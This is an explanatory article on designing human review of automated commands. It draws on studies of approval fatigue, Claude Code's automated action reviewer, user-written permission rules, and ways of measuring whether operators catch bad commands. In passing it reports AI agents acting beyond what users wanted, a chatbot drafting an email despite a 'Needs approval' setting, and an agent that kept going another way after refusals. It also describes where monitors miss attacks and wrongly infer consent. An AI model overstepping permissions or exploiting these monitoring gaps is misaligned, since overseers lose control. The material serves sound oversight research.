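Suppose the overloaded line supplies three sections of the suburb in a row: west, centre and east. Breaker 9 sits between west and centre, and breaker 12 between centre and east. Switch 31 is normally open and can connect the east section to the neighbouring line. The original plan is to close switch 31, which gives the east section a second supply, and then open breaker 12, which detaches that section from the overloaded line, so nobody loses power.

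The operator knows about the crew and changes switch 31 to switch 47 in the first step. Switch 47 connects a third line to the centre section, so the crew is safe. But the edit makes the second step harmful, even though that step is unchanged. It still opens breaker 12, which is the east section's only connection when switch 31 is open, so every home there loses power.

To prevent this, the system has to do five things after an edit:

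1. Check the new command at least as strictly as the old one. Switch 47 must exist, be in working order and lie outside any area that a standing limit closes off.
2. Recompute the effects of the whole plan, which would reveal the blackout.
3. Revise the steps that depended on the old command. Opening breaker 9 instead of breaker 12 would move both the centre and east sections to the third line.
4. Confirm that conditions have not changed while the operator was editing.
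5. Run exactly what the operator approved.

The second and third tasks affect each other. If the centre section uses 2 megawatts and the east section uses 3, the revised plan moves 5 megawatts instead of the original 3. The third line may not have that much spare capacity, so the system has to recompute the effects after revising the steps.

A small edit can have a large effect in software too. HashiCorp's program Terraform sets up and changes servers and networks from a written description. In the company's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one input value, a secret key. Terraform cannot update the item that depends on the key, so the new plan destroys the item and creates a replacement. This item is only a randomly generated name, but an operator who made a similar edit to a live database would want to see the word "destroy" before approving the plan.

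Cocoa, a research assistant that works inside a document editor, automatically revises the steps that depend on an edited one. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan that first collects a few important papers and then searches for related ones. If the user changes the first step to collect prominent authors, the second step no longer makes sense, so Cocoa removes the later steps and writes new ones. In a laboratory study, participants completed 86 steps and made 28 edits to steps, and the system replanned 14 times. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference. An operator would have a stronger reason to want them, since seeing breaker 12 crossed out beside breaker 9 shows how the edit changed the rest of the plan.

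New steps need approval, but asking for it can annoy people. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study thought it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change. Their complaint is reasonable if the second prompt only repeats the request. The system could instead treat the edit as a draft, work out its consequences and ask once, showing any changes the operator did not specify, such as a switch from breaker 12 to breaker 9 or an increase from 3 to 5 megawatts.

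The fourth task can never be complete. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent may learn a tool's state only after using it, and that a request for permission may appear after the agent has made its plan. The system must therefore also stop and return to the operator when a step has an unexpected result. For example, breaker 9 must stay shut if switch 47 fails to close.

### Tying approval to one command in one situation

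An operator approves a particular command in a particular situation, and either can change before the command runs. During a storm, the list of commands on the screen may refresh just as the operator clicks, so the click selects a different command. Or the right command may run after a crew has started work. Terraform's *saved plan* is a useful model for preventing both errors.

Terraform compares the written description with its record of the existing equipment, called the *state*, and lists what it would create, change or destroy. The user can save this plan to a file for a colleague to review. When someone applies the file, Terraform makes only the listed changes. According to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, the file contains a full copy of the description, the inputs and the state that the plan applies to. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform accepts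 no further planning options with a saved plan, so anyone who wants a different result has to make a new plan.

Terraform also rejects a plan if its record, called the state, has changed since the plan was made. According to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's user forum, each version of the state carries a serial number, which rises with every new version, and an identifier for the series it belongs to. The plan file stores both, and both must exactly match the latest state when someone applies the plan. Suppose two engineers make plans when the serial number is 41. When the first engineer applies a plan, the number becomes 42. Terraform then rejects the second engineer's plan as stale, even if a manager has already approved it, because the manager judged it against equipment that has since changed. HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval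 at a time, which avoids such wasted reviews.

The protection has two gaps. Terraform treats a saved plan passed to it as already approved and runs it without a prompt, so the organisation has to control who can submit one. The serial number tracks Terraform's own record, so it doesn't change when someone alters a server by hand. HashiCorp therefore advises teams that skip the approval prompt to make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

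The most serious problem arises when a team reviews one plan and applies another. Software teams often review a preview of a proposed change, and Terraform makes a new plan once they accept it. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* warns that the new plan may differ from the reviewed one, for example because someone has changed the equipment in the meantime. If the team applies the new plan without reviewing it, changes nobody has seen can take effect.

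A control room could follow the same model by storing each approval with the exact commands, their order, the positions of the relevant switches, the loads and the permits in force. But it could not require an exact match, because the current on a line changes constantly and every approval would expire at once. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter. A new permit or a moved switch should always cancel the approval, while a change in load might do so only if it exceeds 5 per cent. Too tight a limit would force operators to approve the same command repeatedly, but the approval may cover a situation they never considered if the limit is too loose.

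The approval should also cover the switch and the breaker together, so the system does not stop with the network half changed.

### Planning together with an agent

Some agents let users help write the plan before any command exists, an approach researchers call *co-planning*. In Magentic-UI, the agent first asks about anything unclear in the request. It then proposes a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Afterwards the user can pause the agent, change the remaining steps or take over its browser. If the agent decides it needs a new plan, it must ask the user to accept that one too.

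Mozannar and colleagues tested the potential benefit of such help on 162 difficult questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model with access to a human-written plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of cases. The test shows that an agent can use correct guidance well, but it did not measure how often real people give such guidance.

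In the study with real users, participants often edited plans to include their own preferences, and many found that the agent followed the plan faithfully. Three were disappointed when it failed to include their changes, and one of them said "it seemed like it had a set idea". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) calls a control that only seems to influence a system a "pseudo-option", and argues that oversight cannot be effective unless the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An edit box that the agent ignores may be worse than none, because an operator who has typed "avoid the neighbouring line" may stop watching that line. The interface should confirm how it has interpreted an edit, or report that it could not apply the edit.

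Cocoa lets users mix planning with execution. They can assign each step to themselves or to the agent, run one step at a time, correct its results and then change the steps that follow. In a study by Feng and colleagues, sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat interface that used the same underlying agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. Their ratings of the results' usefulness did not differ significantly, with a median of 3.5 for both systems. The study supports the claim that users felt more in control, but it did not measure whether the results were correct and so does not show whether Cocoa improves accuracy.

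He and colleagues did measure accuracy. They asked 248 people to supervise an agent on six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, intervene during execution, do both, or do neither.

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 on a five-point scale to between 3.6 and 3.7. All three correct plans became worse on average, and so did one of the flawed ones. Editing helped with another flawed plan, which put two currency transactions into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. None of the people who could not edit the plan got a correct result on this task, compared with 10 to 13 per cent of those who could split the step in two. On the alarm task, where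 the plan was already correct, the success rate was 89 to 95 per cent without editing and 75 to 82 per cent with it.

In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Editing the plan therefore did not help. Of the people who could intervene during execution, 23 per cent got a correct result, compared with 6 per cent of those who could neither intervene nor edit the plan. Over all six tasks, people who could do both had the highest success rate, 56 per cent, but the agent working alone reached 54 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

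He and colleagues had expected that working on a plan would make people more critical of it. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as well placed if people trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. People who could edit the plans did no better than those who could not, and trust was well placed about half the time in both groups. Among those who could not edit, the share who trusted a flawed plan ranged from 79 to 97 per cent, depending on the plan.

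This measure is imperfect, because a flawed plan can still work. One of the three, for paying a credit-card debt, led to a correct result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs, yet trusting it counted as wrong. The trip plan had the top rating but nearly always failed when the agent ran it alone. He and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing people's trust in the execution with what had actually happened. That trust was well placed about 65 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between people who could intervene during execution and those who could not.

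People who took part in planning also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably produce fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer plans to fix and more correct plans that their edits could make worse.

### Do people's changes improve the result?

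Business forecasting provides much more evidence. Many companies use a computer to forecast demand for each product, then have planners adjust the forecast for exceptional circumstances the computer has not taken into account. The adjustment is a parameter edit with a known outcome, so researchers can compare the original and edited forecasts with what customers bought.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic. In an earlier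 article on the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin concluded that planners adjusted forecasts too often.

One plausible explanation is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a figure just looks wrong to them. The control-room operator who moves the load to another line because of the crew is like the planner who knows about a promotion. Lowering the load transfer from 3 megawatts to 2.8 for no particular reason is more like the planners' small changes.

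A study of child-welfare workers also suggests that people override a system well when they have information it lacks. The workers decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline need investigation, with help from a computer-generated risk score. For a time, the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is likely because the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, and the workers could look up the correct information in other data systems (*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, 2020).

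The workers were professionals making real decisions, and researchers did not plant the errors, so the finding is more relevant to practice than most laboratory results. But it concerns how often workers departed from wrong scores and does not establish that children were safer as a result. The workers also chose whether to investigate a call, which is simpler than rewriting a switching plan.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did poorly on average, but this does not mean that human changes are always harmful. A combination can outperform the person and still fall short of the AI. The average also includes many tasks in which people had no information that the AI lacked.

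Editing also affects whether people accept a system. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This can help when they would otherwise reject an algorithm that does better than they do. But in the forecasting study, it was the small changes that often reduced accuracy. An edit button may therefore make operators more willing to accept a system without making its commands any safer. The commands could become more dangerous if operators check them less carefully because they feel in control.

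Only two of the control room's 200 commands in the shift are harmful, so careless edits can easily do as much harm as good. If operators repair one of the harmful commands but make one of the 198 sound ones harmful, the number of harmful commands stays the same. Repairing half of the harmful commands reduces that number only if edits spoil fewer than about one in 200 of the sound ones. Recomputing the effects of each edit can help keep that rate low, since it would catch the mistake with breaker 12.

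Designers can also favour the changes that the evidence supports by making it easy to add a missing fact or constraint, and by asking for a short reason when an operator alters a number the system calculated. A reason such as "crew on the line until noon" is more useful than "looks too high" because a colleague can verify it. Requiring a reason for every edit would be a mistake if it made rejecting or holding a dangerous command slower than approving it.

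To find out whether edits help, an organisation has to record the original command, the edited one and the result. The forecasters could check both figures against actual sales. But when an operator changes switch 31 to switch 47, nobody learns what closing switch 31 would have done. Engineers could simulate both commands on the network, but the simulation would not show the danger to the crew.

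## Deciding which commands an operator must review

An operator does not have time to read a preview, compare options and correct faulty steps for every command. In the control room, checking every command takes 200 minutes, 198 of which are spent on sound ones. The designer therefore has to decide which commands an operator must review and what happens to the rest. Requiring approval for every command can still let most of the dangerous ones through. In an experiment published in August 2026, people working under that rule stopped fewer than one in seven of them.

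### Fatigue and rarity

Approval fatigue is familiar to people who work with AI coding agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Of the survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own conduct.

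The practitioners neglected some requests more than others. About 77 per cent looked more closely when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This informal sorting saves them effort, but they can miss a dangerous command that looks routine.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and motivated. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures modelled on baggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In the control room, one command in a hundred is harmful, although judging a command is a different task from finding an object in a picture.

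Specialists show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

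The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the control room's harmful commands include forgotten permits, wrong switch numbers and outdated load readings, each kind is rarer than one in a hundred, and the operator may be most likely to miss the rarest kind.

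Researchers have found the rarity effect hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. In the experiments in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), however, many of the misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. That is a reason to leave a few seconds between approval and execution so that an operator can take back a mistaken click, though the delay would not help an operator who never noticed the problem.

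Becker and colleagues did find a remedy. Their 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and the T was present in one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. The researchers concluded that the extra targets worked by making that kind of target seem less rare.

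Fatigue and the rarity of harmful commands are separate problems. A break may restore an operator's concentration, but 99 per cent of the commands waiting afterwards are still sound. Dropping review requests at random would reduce the workload without changing that percentage. A filter that mostly removes sound commands from review addresses both problems, because the operator has fewer commands to check and a larger share of them are harmful.

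### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace most of these prompts for many customers. It explained that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

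An approval rate of 97 per cent does not by itself prove that people are careless, since a perfect operator in the control room would approve 99 per cent. The contrast with plans suggests that people push back when a decision seems worth their attention, but they may also reject plans because they want a different approach or because plans contain more faults than single commands. To measure how carefully people review commands, Anthropic needed commands it knew were bad.

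It therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check. The table below shows the outcomes, two of which are calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

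| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89 per cent. The check also stopped nearly all the commands that testers caught. Testers stopped six, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals for every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to only 943, while adding a prompt for each of the many harmless commands.

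Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate did not change. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, but the rarity of dangerous commands may also have contributed, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has learned to expect harmless ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

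The 13.6 per cent catch rate may well not hold for real programmers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also scored the check only on dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have reached 100 per cent. Still, the gap is very large, and even at the early-session rate, more than four out of five dangerous commands got through.

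Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

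### How Claude Code's automated check decides

In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can usually check and reverse them with version control. A language model reviews all other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

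The reviewer works in two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
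|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removed most of the needless blocks but let more unwanted actions through. The test included only 52 unwanted actions, so the true miss rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

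The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that a plausible justification could not lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A human operator who reads a persuasive rationale lacks this protection.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The user hears about it only if the agent asks or if blocks reach three in a row or 20 in a session, when Claude Code returns to manual approval. A mistaken block therefore usually makes the agent retry without interrupting the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the reviewer blocked an agent's attempt to end processes across roughly two thousand computing units, along with deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

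Deliberate attacks are a harder test for the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That figure applies only to those attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Mistakenly closing switch 31 onto a crew would be at least as serious as an error in any of those changes.

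### When people write their own rules

Letting users set an agent's permissions in advance appears to avoid repeated prompts without handing the decision to another machine. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

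One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
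|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with escalation | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved, which had to make up for the time spent writing the rules, was not statistically reliable either.

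The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Reading private information was never necessary for the day's tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without disrupting the tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

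It is harder to explain why this group approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it saw, while the group that had to review every action approved 40 per cent. Cautious people may have chosen "never" and so not been counted, but that would explain only part of the difference. Of the 35 people in this group, 31 saw a prompt for a $12 insurance policy and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not ask for their reasons, and the groups reported similar feelings of control.

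Automated review failed at the same point. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three necessary ones, and allowed only actions that the tasks required to run without review. A person had therefore approved every overreaching action that ran. A good filter can flag the right command without preventing it from running.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because an action counted as overreach if the task did not call for it, and a participant might have wanted the travel insurance anyway. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and the four categories were broad. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later to even out the group sizes, though the result was similar without them. The experiment compares complete designs, so it does not show that rules written by users always do worse.

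The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and seven of these requested overreaching actions. The testers faced one dangerous command in a long series of technical ones. The rarity of dangerous commands, fatigue, unclear prompts, the tasks and the people could all have contributed to the difference.

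### Ways to ration attention

This table compares four ways to reduce the number of decisions an operator must make. They can work together, as they do in Claude Code.

| Method | What the operator reviews | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Commands of a kind that could do serious harm | Protection from dangerous commands that look like a harmless kind |
| Standing rules | Commands that the operator's own rules leave open | Judgement about cases that nobody foresaw |
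| Automated review with escalation | Commands that a second system finds suspicious | Protection from dangers that system cannot recognise, and some insight into why the rest ran |
| Batch review | Many commands together | Speed, and attention to each command |

**Risk tiers** sort commands by what would happen if they were wrong. In the control room, a new speed for a cooling fan could run at once and appear in a log, while any command that sends current into a line where people might be working would wait for consent. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues already think in roughly these terms. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than make changes, and 56 per cent would never give it full control of the computer.

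Someone has to put each command in the right tier, and a command's name may not reveal what it can do. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut failures to 11 per cent but raised needless interruptions to 7 per cent. A control room has far fewer kinds of command than software in general, so engineers could assign the tiers by hand, though they would still have to consider what commands can do in combination.

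A standing rule removes a decision only when it settles it, as Yan's results show, but a rule can also be too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python to run anything given to them, which is nearly as permissive. Users tired of prompts have an obvious motive to write rules that end them. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

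A better rule would be narrow enough that its author can predict what it covers. Yan proposes showing people examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them, and suggesting rules for particular cases, such as messages to one regular recipient. For example, the control-room operator could allow load transfers below 1 megawatt on lines with no registered work.

Software can also learn the rules from a person's past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a system on 205 people's preferences about sharing their data with an AI agent. It predicted their decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy overall and 94.4 per cent on its high-confidence predictions. These figures measure how often the system matched people's choices, not whether those choices were good. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval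 may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system trained on an exhausted operator's approvals could therefore learn to approve commands the operator would reject when rested.

**Automated review** can handle commands that no rule covers, but the operator may find it hard to see what the reviewer is doing. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer with little transparency or control. In one trial, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they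 could not require a prompt.

Commercial agents let users change most permissions later, but only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly did. An operator who cannot withdraw a permission is stuck with a decision made under earlier conditions. The control room's interface should list the commands that ran without review, show the rule or judgement that released each one, and let the operator tighten that rule during the shift.

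A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the operator refuses to close switch 31 because of the crew, the system should not propose closing another switch that feeds the same line. The interface could let the operator choose whether to refuse one command or every command that would energise the line.

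**Batch review** lets an operator judge related commands together, as a programmer does when reviewing all the file changes from one session. It suits work that can wait, such as tomorrow's planned switching. It also makes the commands' combined effect easier to see, and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is some evidence that people examine larger units more critically. But the overloaded line cannot wait until the end of the shift, and conditions may change between review and execution. A single "approve all" button would also let a careless operator approve 50 commands with one click. Harmful commands would still be just as rare, with only two in a list of all 200.

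### Twenty commands instead of 200

Suppose the control-room operator reviews all 200 commands and, tired from reviewing so many, stops only 20 per cent of the harmful ones. This catch rate is an assumption, though it is close to what Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session. The review takes 200 minutes, and on average 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 of the two harmful commands still run.

Now suppose that a filter holds 20 commands for review, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and lets the other 180 run. Suppose also that the operator, with fewer commands to check, stops 70 per cent of the harmful ones held. On average, 0.2 harmful commands run without review and 1.8 reach the operator, who misses 30 per cent of them, or 0.54. In total, 0.74 harmful commands run, less than half as many as before, and the review takes 20 minutes.

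The assumed filter is plausible. If the fast stage of Claude Code's reviewer performed as well on switching commands as it did on coding actions, it would hold about 19 of the 200 commands and catch 93 per cent of the harmful ones. The operator's 70 per cent is more doubtful. The filter raises harmful commands from 1 to 9 per cent of what the operator sees, and in Wolfe's experiment a similar increase cut misses from 30 to 16 per cent. But Yan's participants blocked only 54 per cent of the overreaching actions that an accurate filter sent them, even though most of the prompts they saw were for such actions.

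The overall catch rate is *f* × *c*, where *f* is the share of harmful commands that the filter holds and *c* is the share of these held commands that the operator stops. The following table shows how the overall rate changes with *f* and *c*. All the rates are assumptions except the catch rate in the third row, which comes from Yan's experiment.

| Arrangement | Filter holds (*f*) | Operator stops (*c*) | Minutes of checking | Harmful commands that run |
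|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | every command | 20% | 200 | 1.60 |
| Hold 20 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0.74 |
| Hold 20, operator like Yan's participants | 90% | 54% | 20 | 1.03 |
| Hold 20, operator no more careful than before | 90% | 20% | 20 | 1.64 |
| Hold 20, weak filter | 30% | 70% | 20 | 1.58 |

If the operator is no more careful than before, the filter saves three hours but stops slightly fewer harmful commands. A designer should therefore use some of the saved time for better checks. At five minutes per held command, long enough to telephone a crew, the review would still take 100 minutes, half as long as reviewing everything. The same filter would hold about three of a storm's 30 commands, although a storm may well produce a larger share of risky ones. The operator would also see fewer ordinary commands and might become less skilled at judging them.

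The system could also refuse all 20 held commands automatically. Only 0.2 harmful commands would then run, but 18.2 sound ones would be refused. Compared with an operator who releases every sound command, the system would refuse about 34 more sound commands for each additional harmful one it stopped. Many such blocks are acceptable in Claude Code because its agent usually finds another way within seconds. In the control room, each refusal might leave a line overloaded, so releasing sound commands is as much the operator's job as stopping harmful ones.

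The assumed 90 per cent may also be far too high for errors like the command to close switch 31. A filter that works from the same data as the AI system would probably let that command through, so *f* could be close to zero for this kind of error, however careful the operator is. A risk tier that holds every command to energise a line where people might be working would stop it for review even without data on the permit, though the operator would still have to look the permit up.

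## Testing whether operators catch bad commands

A clear preview, a hold button and a sensible filter do not guarantee that operators stop bad commands, and approval and override rates alone do not show whether they do. If two commands in a shift are harmful, a control-room operator who rejects only those two and one who rejects only two sound commands both approve 99 per cent, but their catch rates are 100 per cent and zero.

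Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which likewise could mean either that the system is good and users are attentive, or that the system is worse and users click without reading. A change in the rate is also hard to interpret, since overrides may rise because the system has got worse or because operators have become more suspicious.

Asking operators how carefully they checked is not enough to establish whether they catch bad commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished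 code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish catches from misses either. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but they probably spent some of that time repairing it.

Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness, because a person can trust a system highly and still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this ability directly. Twenty of them used novices, so an organisation cannot assume the results apply to its trained staff.

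### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Bad commands stopped or corrected in time, divided by all bad commands | Protection against the system's errors |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Sound commands refused, divided by all sound commands | The cost of that protection |
| Quality of edits | Edited commands that are safe and do the job, divided by all edited commands | Whether operators' changes help |
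| Time margin | Time available minus time needed to intervene | Whether a correct decision comes soon enough |

Zhu and Cai would add the operator's mental load and how well the system recovers after an intervention.

The time margin needs careful measurement because a problem can be noticed long before it is stopped. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before the company ended it. Recording only review times would have made the response look fast. The margin also shrinks when many cases arrive at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle 50 a week, the last case would wait almost two years.

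Operators should take the test while doing their ordinary work. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. An operator who is just waiting for a test command will be quicker. Averaging only the successful interventions is also a mistake, because it leaves out operators who ran out of time.

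### Relying on good advice and resisting bad advice

When people give their own answer before seeing a system's advice, researchers can calculate two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the original answer.

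Suppose the control-room operator works through a set of old cases. In 20 of them the operator's first answer is wrong and the system is right. The operator switches in 16, so relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. In another ten the operator's first answer is right and the system is wrong. The operator keeps that answer in four, so relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. Overall, the operator follows the system in 22 of the 30 disagreements, or 73 per cent, but that combined rate doesn't show that six of the 22 switches gave up a correct answer.

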